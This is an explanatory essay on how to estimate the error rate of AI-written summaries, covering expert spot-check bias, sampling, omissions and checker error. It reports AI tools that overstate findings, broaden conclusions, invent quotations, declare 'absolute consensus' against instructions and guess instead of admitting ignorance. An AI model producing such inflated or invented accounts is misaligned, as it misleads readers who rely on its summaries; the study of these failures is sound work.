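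Tichenor's study also tested what readers took away. People read the articles and said what they remembered, and the scientists then judged those statements. Nearly all the scientists had approved of the articles, but on average they accepted only 64.5% of the statements. An expert's approval of a text therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will get the broad story right. Some of this must be ordinary forgetting. But readers did better with articles based on press releases or journal papers (72%) than with those based on public meetings (56%), so the writing or the topic probably had an effect as well.

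### Right details, wrong story

A text can also pass every check of its details and still mislead the reader. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example. David Schultz had already led a human review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Only 18 discuss it in any depth, and the other 84 mention it in passing. The researchers gave all 102 articles to three AI tools (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM) and asked each to build a database with one row per article, including a supporting quotation.

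Codex supplied 100 quotations, and every one appeared word for word on the page Codex cited, so an expert who spot-checked them would have found nothing wrong. Claude Code supplied 101 genuine quotations but gave the wrong page number for 3. NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101.

All three tools also recognised the 18 substantial articles. But Codex misclassified 66 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34. A reader of the Codex database would think 84 articles (the 18 plus the 66) had examined the Spanish plume in depth, nearly five times the real number.

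The tools made a similar mistake when they wrote prose. When asked where the literature agreed, all three expressed more confidence than the articles justified. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one. Two experts who didn't know which tool had written which text rated all three higher for truthfulness than for insight. The expert who hadn't worked on the original review gave them 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for truthfulness and 2.3 to 2.5 for insight.

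This is a single topic, and distinguishing a passing mention from a substantial one takes judgement. Schultz made that distinction in the earlier review and was also one of the two experts. Another meteorologist might have classified a few articles differently, but very unlikely as many as 66.

Summaries of single studies can mislead in a subtler way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, using 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three kinds of change that make a finding sound broader:

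- The summary drops a quantity or limit, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general.
- The summary moves a result from the past tense to the present. Utrecht University gives the example of a treatment that "was effective in this study" and then simply "is effective".
- The summary turns a description into advice, such as that doctors should consider a particular diet.

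The six models already mentioned for exaggerating scientific claims produced such conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts did. The three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. For 100 medical abstracts, the shares of texts with at least one broad conclusion were as follows:

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
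| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made matters worse for all of them except Claude. Nearly all the changes also went in the same direction. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3. Errors this one-sided will not cancel out across many summaries, as random errors roughly might.

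In one example, the original abstract said that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes and did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary gets the drug, the disease and the age group right, but it omits the doses and the 26-week period and adds the word "safe".

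Peters and Chin-Yee write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion, but this is a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). Broad conclusions appeared in 20% of the abstracts and 89% of the summaries, which is about four and a half times as many. They also report that AI summaries were nearly five times as likely to generalise as summaries by medical experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. That is also an odds ratio, so the difference between the shares must be smaller than fivefold.

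### Is a broader conclusion an error?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee treat the original's wording as the standard, so any broader wording counts against the model, even if the evidence would support it. Abstracts are deliberately cautious, and scientists routinely go further in the discussion sections of their papers. People also read summaries partly to learn what a finding means. On this view, the study measures how far summaries depart from the text but can't show whether a departure is an exaggeration or a reasonable inference.

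This is a fair criticism of some of the examples. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would feel misled by the change. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that they didn't check whether the broader claims were warranted, but argue that anyone who asks for a summary of a text is entitled to its conclusions.

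The objection is weaker for full articles. The researchers compared those summaries with the articles themselves, and the odds of a broad conclusion were still more than six times as high in the AI versions. The human experts who summarised the same articles did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, so a summary can be useful without broadening the conclusions.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with two newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He did not reliably see the same broadening. Grawitch says that a test on one paper can't show that the problem has gone away. Still, the percentages from early 2025 may no longer hold.

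The wording matters if it affects readers. In a later experiment, reported in *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in different versions. Some were general statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", while others were in the past tense or contained a hedge such as "might". Participants rated how widely each finding applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. On average, the past tense lowered the rating by 0.36 points and hedging lowered it by 0.30. (These averages include 100 sets of answers from two chatbots.) People also rated how likely they were to read more about a finding, share it or use it, and the past tense lowered those ratings by only 0.05 points.

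So changing the tense alters what readers conclude, though not by much. Laypeople interpreted the general statements more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and the past tense made less difference to laypeople than to either group of experts. An expert checking a summary may therefore read a broad sentence with the usual limits in mind and approve it, without noticing that other readers will take it more literally.

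### When one detail carries the story

Getting one important detail wrong can ruin an otherwise accurate text. In 2024 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, published a paper on radioactive particles left by British atomic bomb tests in the Montebello Islands, off Western Australia. Her team had made 51 measurements. In March 2025, she found that the publisher, Elsevier, had added AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract, and that these said the study rested on three measurements. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports that the AI had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research she cited.

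A newspaper survey would have recorded this as one wrong number, a type of error that American sources rated 2.8 for severity on average. In a summary with 30 claims, it would mean a claim error rate of about 3%. But three measurements could not have supported the paper's conclusions, and Williams-Hoffman said she would throw out any paper in her field that analysed only three samples. A scientist who believed the AI text would have dismissed the findings, even if the text had described them all correctly.

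Elsevier told Times Higher Education that the feature was a short test with human oversight, that it had clearly labelled the answers as AI-generated, and that links to the sources encouraged users to check them. The full paper was the right place to check, but someone who has just read that a study rests on three measurements has little reason to open it.

It is more useful to ask whether correcting the detail would change what the reader concludes or does than to rely on an error rate or an average severity score, neither of which would pick out this mistake. Correcting 3 to 51 gives a specialist who would have ignored the study a reason to read it. Putting the coffee result back into the past tense would change very little. Restoring the doses and the 26 weeks to the dulaglutide summary could matter a great deal to a doctor, but hardly at all to somebody who only wants to know what the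 drug is for.

The midwife can try this with the two errors she found. If the summary gives March as the date the ward closed and it closed in May, correcting the date probably doesn't change the explanation of the closure. But if the summary attributes the closure to a staffing rule that took effect in April, the date matters, because a closure in May could have been a response to the rule and one in March couldn't. The number of beds matters if the summary's argument is that the ward was too small to be safe. So before she decides that an error is minor, she has to check what else in the summary depends on that detail. For an omission, she can ask what would change if she added the missing fact.

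Checkers may exaggerate the importance of a mistake they are proud to have caught. A more careful test would give one group of readers the original summary and another group the corrected one, then compare their conclusions. That is too much work for a single summary, but reasonable for a company or researcher evaluating a system.

Knowing how often errors change the reader's conclusion would make error rates easier to interpret. Suppose 1 in 20 errors does, a figure invented for illustration. For the system that gets 2% of its claims wrong, 45% of 30-claim summaries would contain an error, but only about 3% would contain one that changes the reader's conclusion. That 3% doesn't include summaries that mislead without making a false claim.

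Errors that seem harmless individually can add up. Reclassifying one article in the Codex database as a passing mention wouldn't change anyone's view of research on the Spanish plume, but reclassifying all 66 would cut the number of articles that discuss it in depth from 84 to 18.

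## Are the details an expert can check typical of the rest?

The midwife could check a quarter of the claims about her ward, and a fifth of those were wrong. How bad the whole summary is depends mostly on the three quarters that she couldn't check. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the two groups:

overall error rate = c × e(checkable) + (1 − c) × e(uncheckable)

Here c is the share of claims that the expert can check, e(checkable) is the error rate among those claims, and e(uncheckable) is the error rate among the others.

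Suppose that 20% of the checkable claims in a summary are wrong but only 5% of the others. With c at 0.25, the overall error rate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5%, or 8.75%. If the midwife took 20% as the rate for the whole summary, her estimate would be more than twice the true rate. Now suppose that in another summary, 2% of the checkable claims and 10% of the others are wrong. The overall rate is then 8%, and an estimate of 2% would be a quarter of the true rate. The two summaries are about equally accurate, but she would judge the second to be far more accurate than the first.

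Her estimate is off by (1 − c) × [e(checkable) − e(uncheckable)], which makes it 11.25 percentage points too high for one summary and 6 points too low for the other. Asking more midwives from her ward wouldn't reduce this bias, because they would check the same ten claims. Checking a random sample of claims would avoid it, provided that somebody could check every claim in the sample.

If she assumes nothing about the 30 claims she can't judge, she knows only that between 2 and 32 of the 40 (5% to 80%) are wrong. A colleague with different knowledge would help more than another midwife. If the hospital's accountant checked 12 of the 30 and found them all correct, the range would narrow to between 5% and 50%.

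### Rare, specialist and precise details

Experts can often check details that few other people know, and models are especially likely to get such details wrong when they answer from memory. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that don't exist, cites several studies which found that models make things up more often about concepts that are rarer in their training text. This is a particular worry in health and law, because both are full of rare terms and people often consult a model when they lack the expertise to judge its answer.

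*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) compares what models write about famous and obscure subjects. GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factuality on famous subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on obscure ones. If we read these scores as shares of correct claims, 12% to 26% of its claims about famous subjects were wrong, compared with 37% to 50% for obscure ones. The gap was wider for Llama and Qwen models, which scored about twice as high on famous subjects as on obscure ones.

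Precise claims are also easier to get wrong than vague ones. AA-Omniscience, a test of models' factual memory by Jackson and colleagues, includes a question about the heat content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The test counts "28.0" as wrong and "25" as only partly correct. A summary that said coke "gives off a lot of heat" would pass any check. Experts notice exact figures, so their spot checks may concentrate on the claims with the least room for error.

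### Copied names and unsupported interpretations

A model given the right document can copy the number of beds, but it has to generate any interpretation that the document doesn't contain. This is a reason to expect the opposite bias, in which names and numbers are more reliable than the rest of the summary.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested how well AI tools handle the sort of document collection a reporter might have. They gathered 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). In July and August 2025 they put five questions to ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which answers from uploaded documents and cites passages in them. The questions ranged in specificity from a request for the main arguments for a ban to a request for the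 arguments in one Supreme Court case, point by point, with page numbers for the testimony.

The researchers asked each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded, except in ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. This produced 40 answers, which one of the researchers checked sentence by sentence. Twelve answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

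Most of the hallucinations were not invented names or numbers. Some were unsupported descriptions of the documents, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience." Others left out the source of an opinion, so that a senator's view of the dangers of TikTok was presented as fact. The exceptions included several made-up quotations and an acronym that a tool had expanded wrongly.

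An expert who checked only the names, dates and case numbers in these answers would have passed nearly all of them. Hagar and colleagues conclude that "facts and entities are likely accurate" and that journalists should look more closely at interpretation and attribution. This is probably good advice for work with supplied documents, though the study is small. It covers one topic, relies on one person's judgement and tests tools that have since changed.

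It also reports what kinds of errors occurred but not how many claims of each kind the answers contained, and the formula requires both. The published averages imply about 36 hallucinations in all. Suppose, for illustration, that 6 concerned plain facts and 30 concerned interpretation. If the answers contained 600 factual claims and 300 interpretive ones, the error rates would be 1% and 10%. If they contained 150 and 750, both rates would be 4%, and the factual claims would be no more reliable than the rest. The first case is more plausible because answers about court cases are usually full of names and dates.

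The same problem affects a larger breakdown. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that 95% of the errors in AI summaries of whole books added something the book didn't contain, while 5% misrepresented something it did. Wrong entities, such as one character in place of another, made up 45% of the smaller group, or a little over 2% of all errors. Errors in names could be more common than that, because the additions could include invented names, which the breakdown doesn't count separately.

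The researchers recorded both parts of the calculation for the articles on the "Spanish plume" weather pattern, so the two can be compared directly. OpenAI's Codex supplied 100 quotations, all correct, and 102 judgements of whether an article discussed the subject in depth, 66 of them wrong. If a reader could check only the quotations, c would be about 0.5, e(checkable) 0% and e(uncheckable) 65%. The overall error rate was 33%, but the reader would have found none of the errors. These results come from one database and one difficult judgement repeated 102 times, so error rates on other tasks may be lower.

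Whether the details an expert can check make a summary look better or worse than it is seems to depend on where the model got its facts. They probably make it look worse if the model wrote from memory, and better if it worked from a document that contains those details. The midwife can sometimes find out which applies. If the summary gets the number of beds wrong but links to a page that gives it correctly, the model misread or ignored that page, which is a reason to doubt what else it took from there. If no linked page mentions beds, the model may have guessed, and figures it could copy from the health ministry's report may be much more accurate.

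### Differences between topics

Newspaper surveys don't consistently show that specialist material is less accurate. Earlier surveys found more errors in specialised reporting, but Tillinghast's San Jose survey found errors in 32% of specialty stories, compared with nearly 63% of general-interest ones. Local government stories (58%) and police and court stories (40%) fell in between.

The San Jose figures appear to come from roughly 50 specialty stories and roughly 50 general ones, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for a 31-point gap. Tillinghast suggests that specialised subjects are narrow and well defined, so reporters and sources tend to see them the same way. General news often involves people who are seldom in the news and events that fit no familiar pattern, which leaves more room for misunderstanding.

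That may be right, but "specialised" also covered different things. The San Jose specialty stories were mostly about education and transport, and a reporter who has covered the school board for years probably finds its budget easier to understand than a new immunology paper. So a reader who finds errors in stories about her own specialism can't tell just from its being a specialism whether the rest of the newspaper is better or worse.

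AI systems are also uneven across subjects, and not always where people would expect. Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions from 42 topics, and found that weaker models had their own strong and weak fields, as the leading ones did. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An engineer who judged it by its engineering answers would have overestimated how well it answers questions about law or history.

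Accuracy also varies by language. Chatbots answering questions about BBC stories did worse in Hindi than in five other languages, and *The Chronicles of RiDiC* attributes lower factual precision in Chinese to less training material. GPT-5's accuracy gap between well-known and rare subjects, however, was much smaller in Chinese. A subject's location had no consistent effect on accuracy.

These differences matter most when a summary combines material from several languages or fields. An English summary of a court case in Lucknow might take the facts of the case from Hindi newspapers and the legal background from English websites. A local reporter could check the facts, and a law professor in London could check the background. They might reach quite different opinions of the summary without either making a mistake.

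### How often models guess

An expert is likely to ask about details that a model doesn't know. The model can then admit it, leave the detail out or guess. Artificial Analysis, the firm where Jackson and colleagues work, measures how often models guess and calls the result the "hallucination rate". The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that weren't fully correct:

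guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its guessing rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. It gave wrong answers to 20% of all the questions, and 25% of the 80 answers it gave were wrong. The 25% figure is the closest to what a reader of a summary sees, because the reader doesn't see the questions the model declined.

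Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates for several models in late October 2026. The other columns in this table come from the same results or are calculated from them, ignoring partly correct answers.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate | Questions answered wrongly | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
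| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers and also the most wrong ones. An expert who counted only errors would think it had given fewer correct answers than Gemini 4 Argon, which declined to answer about half of the questions.

OpenAI's models guess at least as often as Claude Opus 5.5. In mid-November, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate can also change a lot between models from the same company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. An opinion formed by checking an OpenAI model in the summer could therefore have been badly out of date by the autumn.

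None of these figures is an error rate for summaries. The test measures recall, since the models get no documents and can't search. The questions are all in English, and Jackson and colleagues chose ones that only an expert could answer. The models are also told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which people who ask for a 500-word summary usually don't mention. Models that are good at recall aren't necessarily good with documents, as OpenAI's o3 showed.

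The guessing rate can still help predict what a spot check would find. Suppose a summary calls for ten local details that appear in none of the model's sources. If the rates carried over from the test, a model that guesses 59% of the time would state about six of them wrongly, and an expert would notice. A model that guesses 4% of the time would probably state none wrongly. Its summary would contain fewer false claims but also fewer of the facts the reader wanted.

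### What the summary leaves out

The formula has no term for omissions. Both c and the two error rates describe only sentences that are in the summary, so a missing fact affects none of them, even if an expert checks every sentence.

For the meeting summaries in the CJR test, for example, Schellmann's team used transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in Clayton County, Georgia, in Cleveland, and in Long Beach, New York. They gave each chatbot three differently worded requests for a short summary and three for a long one, then compared the results with summaries written by people. Each long summary took people three to four hours and the chatbots about a minute.

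Suppose a long human summary contains 40 facts and ChatGPT-4o's contains 20 of them and no others, since the team found a share of about half for the chatbots. Suppose also that each of the 20 has a 1% chance of being wrong, slightly more than ChatGPT-4o's error rate in the test, and that errors are independent. An expert who checks all 20 then has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of finding no error, even though the summary omits the other 20 facts.

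A score of 50% may be too harsh. The team treated the human summaries as the standard, but two careful people summarising a three-hour meeting would also choose somewhat different facts. CJR doesn't report how far two human summaries overlapped. If they shared only 70% of their facts, a chatbot's 50% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%. The chatbots' short summaries included more facts than the human ones, which suggests that the chatbots weren't simply failing to find information.

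The problem was more extreme in a second CJR test. The team gave five AI research tools four award-winning academic papers, each of which cited between 31 and 79 other works, and asked for lists of related papers. Semantic Scholar in one case found about half of a paper's citations, but most of the tools found fewer than 6%, and often none. Someone could confirm that every paper on such a list exists and is relevant without learning anything about the papers the tool missed. A citation list is an imperfect standard, since authors leave out relevant work, but the tools also disagreed with each other and gave different results a few days later.

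Newer models still leave things out. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than the older GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of answering questions about software, because it omitted key facts more often. A reader who checked only the facts it stated could not have noticed this decline.

People with first-hand knowledge can catch some omissions. In San Jose, 19% of the errors that sources marked were omissions, nearly as many as the general factual errors (21%). But sources could notice an omission only if they already knew what had been left out. The midwife may notice that the summary doesn't mention the hospital's two failed attempts to recruit staff, because she sat on the interview panels. If it also leaves out a loan that the hospital couldn't repay, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Somebody would have to start from the hospital's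 accounts to find that omission.

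## How many details should be checked, and which ones?

Suppose the midwife had checked ten of the 40 claims in her summary, chosen at random, and again found two errors. She could then estimate how many of the other claims are wrong without knowing how the system works, but the estimate would be very rough. The 95% interval for the claim error rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate were below that range, she would find two or more errors in ten random claims less than 2.5% of the time. If it were above that range, she would find two or fewer less than 2.5% of the time.

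That interval applies to a very long text, or to everything the system would write in answer to similar requests. Her summary has only 40 claims, and she has checked ten of them, so the range for this text is slightly narrower, from 2 to 20 wrong claims (5% to 50%). When she checked only the claims she happened to know about, the number could have been anywhere from 2 to 32. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) distinguish between these two kinds of range in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. Anyone can calculate the wider range from the verdicts alone, but the narrower one requires choosing the claims at random, and it will still miss the true number up to 5% of the time.

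If ten randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the claim error rate could still be 26%, because at that rate about one in 20 random samples of ten would contain no errors. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n checks without an error is roughly 3/n. This gives 30% for ten checks, which is a little too high, but the approximation is close above about 30 checks. The limit is about 5% after 60 checks without an error and 1% after 300.

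Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *One note in three*, an audit of "AI scribes", which write medical notes from recorded consultations. Language models flagged possible errors in 565 notes and then tried to refute them, which left 618 possible errors. An independent clinician examined 12 of these at random and agreed with all 12. The reported interval for that agreement rate is 75.8% to 100%, so up to about 150 of the 618 could still be false alarms.

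Even these wide intervals aren't valid for the midwife's original ten claims, because the formulas account only for chance error in a random sample. She chose claims she could check from her work, and such claims can be more or less accurate than the rest of a summary.

### List, draw, look up

The remedy is to choose the claims first and then research them. The midwife would list every claim in the summary, draw some at random and look up whatever she doesn't know. If she draws a claim about the hospital's debt, she has to read the accounts or ask somebody who has.

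Software can list the details to check. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers, GPT-5.4 extracts the verifiable claims from each section and compares them with the original paper. It labels each claim as supported, contradictory or "neutral", meaning a plausible addition that the original neither states nor contradicts. A second AI system then re-examines the contradictory claims, which removes some false alarms but can't catch errors that GPT-5.4 labelled as supported. The method also skips the conclusion, which readers of summaries should check.

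Some claims will be impossible to settle. Replacing them with easier ones would bring back the bias that the draw was meant to remove. It is better to calculate the error rate twice, counting all unresolved claims as right the first time and as wrong the second. If a sample has two errors, seven correct claims and one unresolved claim, its error rate is between 20% and 30%.

Software can also pick out suspicious passages. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of witness testimony will contain made-up details, and aims to point out unsupported claims and omissions to a person. This is a good way to find errors to correct, but the flagged claims are likely to be wrong more often than the rest, so an expert who wants to estimate the overall error rate has to keep them separate from the claims chosen at random.

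A list of the summary's claims can't reveal omissions. To find those, the expert has to pick passages of the source document at random and check whether each contains something the summary should have included but didn't. If the midwife had the minutes of the meeting at which the board closed her ward, she could read 20 random paragraphs. If none contained an important fact missing from the summary, that would suggest that fewer than about 15% of all the paragraphs do. But one missing fact can spoil a summary, so reading all the minutes would be much better if she had time.

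### Claims that carry the conclusion

A purely random draw is as likely to pick the hospital's postcode as the reason for the closure. An expert with limited time may prefer to sort the claims into groups, called strata, and check more of the important ones. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as the expert draws at random within each group and weights each group by its size.

Suppose five of the 40 claims support the summary's main conclusion. The midwife checks all five and finds two wrong. She also samples seven of the other 35 and finds one wrong. Each of those seven represents five claims, so the estimated number of errors is 2 + 5 × 1, or 7 of the 40 (17.5%). Dividing the three errors found by the 12 claims checked would give a higher rate, 25%, because it puts far too much weight on the five important claims.

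If she checks all five important claims, she will know for certain how many of them are wrong, provided her verdicts are right. But she will know less about the other 35 than if she had picked all 12 claims to check at random from the whole summary.

Choi and colleagues measured how much the division of checks can affect an estimate of a model's accuracy. They grouped the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions by its stated confidence. Because they already knew the right answers, they could simulate thousands of partial checks and compare each estimate with the true accuracy. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 checks, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when the checks were divided equally among the groups, and by 2.5 points when they were divided in proportion to group size.

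A random sample of 200 without groups would have been off by about 2.8 points. Sorting therefore helped a little, but dividing the checks equally was worse than not sorting, because it put too many checks in small groups. The models' confidence was often much too high, but that didn't bias the estimates because the researchers used it only for sorting. A midwife could likewise sort claims by how doubtful they look without biasing the result.

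### Many claims or many summaries

A company that wants to know how accurate its product is needs a narrower interval than an expert with ten claims can get. The usual formula for the number of independent claims to check is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected error rate and d is the margin of error. Estimating a rate of about 10% to within 5 points takes 138 claims. Getting within 2 points takes 864.

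These numbers assume that the claims are independent. Because errors tend to cluster in particular summaries, the company learns less about its product from ten claims in one summary than from ten claims in ten summaries. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the claims in a summary are. It is 0 if they resemble each other no more than claims from different summaries do, and 1 if every summary is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If the company checks m claims from each summary, it has to multiply the total number of checks by the "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, ten claims per summary give a design effect of 2.8, so the company needs about 387 claims instead of 138.

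| Claims checked per summary | Design effect | Claims needed | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 138 | 138 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 194 | 65 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 249 | 50 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 387 | 39 |

If a new summary and its sources take a long time to understand, checking several claims in each summary may still take less time overall. Three to five claims per summary seems a sensible compromise at this correlation.

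The effect can be larger in practice. Fox and colleagues report that 10.5% of 5,898 possible errors survived the attempts to refute them. Their 8.9% to 12.1% interval for this share, which allows for clustering, is about twice as wide as the one that treats every possible error as independent. That implies a design effect of about 4, so the 5,898 possible errors provided roughly as much information as 1,400 independent ones. This may be partly because the software sometimes listed the same mistake more than once.

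The midwife can ignore the design effect if she only wants to judge the summary in front of her, because a random sample of its 40 claims represents all 40, however strongly errors cluster. The design effect matters when she uses the result to judge the system's next summary.

### Two stories a day

In 2011 Stray proposed that newsrooms continuously check random samples of their own work. One person would check a couple of stories a day by asking the people named in each story or having an uninvolved reporter verify it. A single day's results would mean little, but over time they would add up to a running estimate of the share of stories with an error.

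In Stray's example, a newsroom publishes 1,000 stories a month and checks 60, which is supposed to give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, or 6 points over three months. But the surveys that prompted the proposal found errors in about half of stories, and at that rate the margins would be about 12 and 7 points. A 10-point margin would be right for an error rate of about 21%. To get that margin at a 50% error rate, the newsroom would have to check 88 stories a month, or about three a day.

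The difference affects how soon a newsroom could see progress. Stray imagines an error rate that falls from about 50% to 35% in a year. If the newsroom compared only the first month with the last, the 15-point drop would have a margin of error of 17 points and could be due to chance. Comparing the first three months with the last three reduces the margin to 10 points. Stray also suggests separate figures for each desk, but splitting 60 stories among six desks would leave ten each, with a margin of about 30 points.

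Random checks are still a good proposal, and they would suit AI summaries even better because the source documents are often at hand. They also find errors that nobody complained about. Stray wanted newsrooms to plot the estimated number of errors next to the number corrected, to show how many they leave uncorrected. An AI company could plot its estimated errors next to user complaints.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. A random sample of 356 notes would give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points at most, before allowing for clustering by physician. But if physicians choose which notes to rate, that margin is unreliable, because they may skip the notes they are too busy to read closely.

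### What experts miss

All of these calculations assume that the checker is always right. Two recent medical studies suggest how far that is from the truth.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department, where a language model drafted the discharge papers for 58 of the patients and doctors corrected them before signing. The doctors missed 4 of 22 unsupported additions (18%) and 16 of 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly (73%). With only 22 errors of each kind, neither rate is precise, but chance can't easily explain a gap that large. An invented statement stands out to a doctor who knows the patient, while a wrongly expanded abbreviation can look normal.

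The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't just signing without reading. The raters considered none of the discrepancies in the final records serious. By the rule of three, even with no serious discrepancies in 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate could still be about 5%.

The model made these errors by itself, so the totals of 22 include only the ones that somebody recognised. Researchers can avoid that problem by planting errors. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 CT scan reports in three versions each, with zero to seven deliberate errors per version. Two radiologists read each version next to the original report without knowing what had changed. On average, they logged 70% to 84% as many errors as the model had planted.

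The 70% to 84% figures compare the total number of errors the radiologists logged with the total number planted. Some of what they logged may not have been planted errors, so they may have caught a smaller share. They also rated only 29% of the errors they logged as clinically significant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to be. Planted errors may not resemble real ones closely enough to give a reliable miss rate.

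An older test produced similar numbers. According to the review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors inserted into 200 radiology reports, and less senior doctors found 80.0%. People in such tests know they are looking for mistakes, but in everyday work they may not read everything. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verify about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. If they caught 80% of the errors in the part they verified, and errors were equally common in the rest, they would miss 44% of all errors.

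Experts also raise false alarms. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* mentions a study in which AI models and people extracted the same information from hospital records. The AI was right in nearly half of the cases where they differed. In another study, *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 50 passages that a model had flagged for wrong negation, such as a missing "no". Both confirmed 12 of them, and at least one confirmed 31, so the model raised 38 false alarms if both radiologists must agree, or 19 if one is enough.

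A reviewer's strictness can affect how many errors are counted more than its skill does. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer a strict instruction and then a lenient one, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Anyone measuring a miss rate therefore has to first decide what counts as an error.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

If a checker's miss rate and false-alarm rate are known, simple algebra can correct the error count. Let θ be the true claim error rate, s the share of wrong claims that the checker catches, and f the share of correct claims that the checker wrongly marks. The share of claims marked as wrong is then

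observed rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If an expert marks 20% of claims as wrong, catches 70% of real errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct claims, the corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. Of every 100 claims, about 23 would be wrong. The expert would catch about 16 of those and wrongly mark about 4 of the 77 correct ones.

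Missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out, so correcting for them can raise or lower the estimated error rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out where the correction changes direction when a language model does the checking, and the same algebra applies to people. This expert's uncorrected count is right only when about 14% of claims are wrong. It is too low above that rate and too high below it. If just 2% of claims were wrong, the expert would mark 6.3% of them, mostly false alarms. An expert who finds very few errors in a good system should therefore recheck each one before reporting a rate.

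The correction also increases the uncertainty, because dividing by s − f, here 0.65, stretches every interval by about half. For two errors in ten, the interval widens from 3% to 56% to 0% to 78%. When a checker can barely tell correct claims from incorrect ones, s − f is close to zero and the result is useless, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

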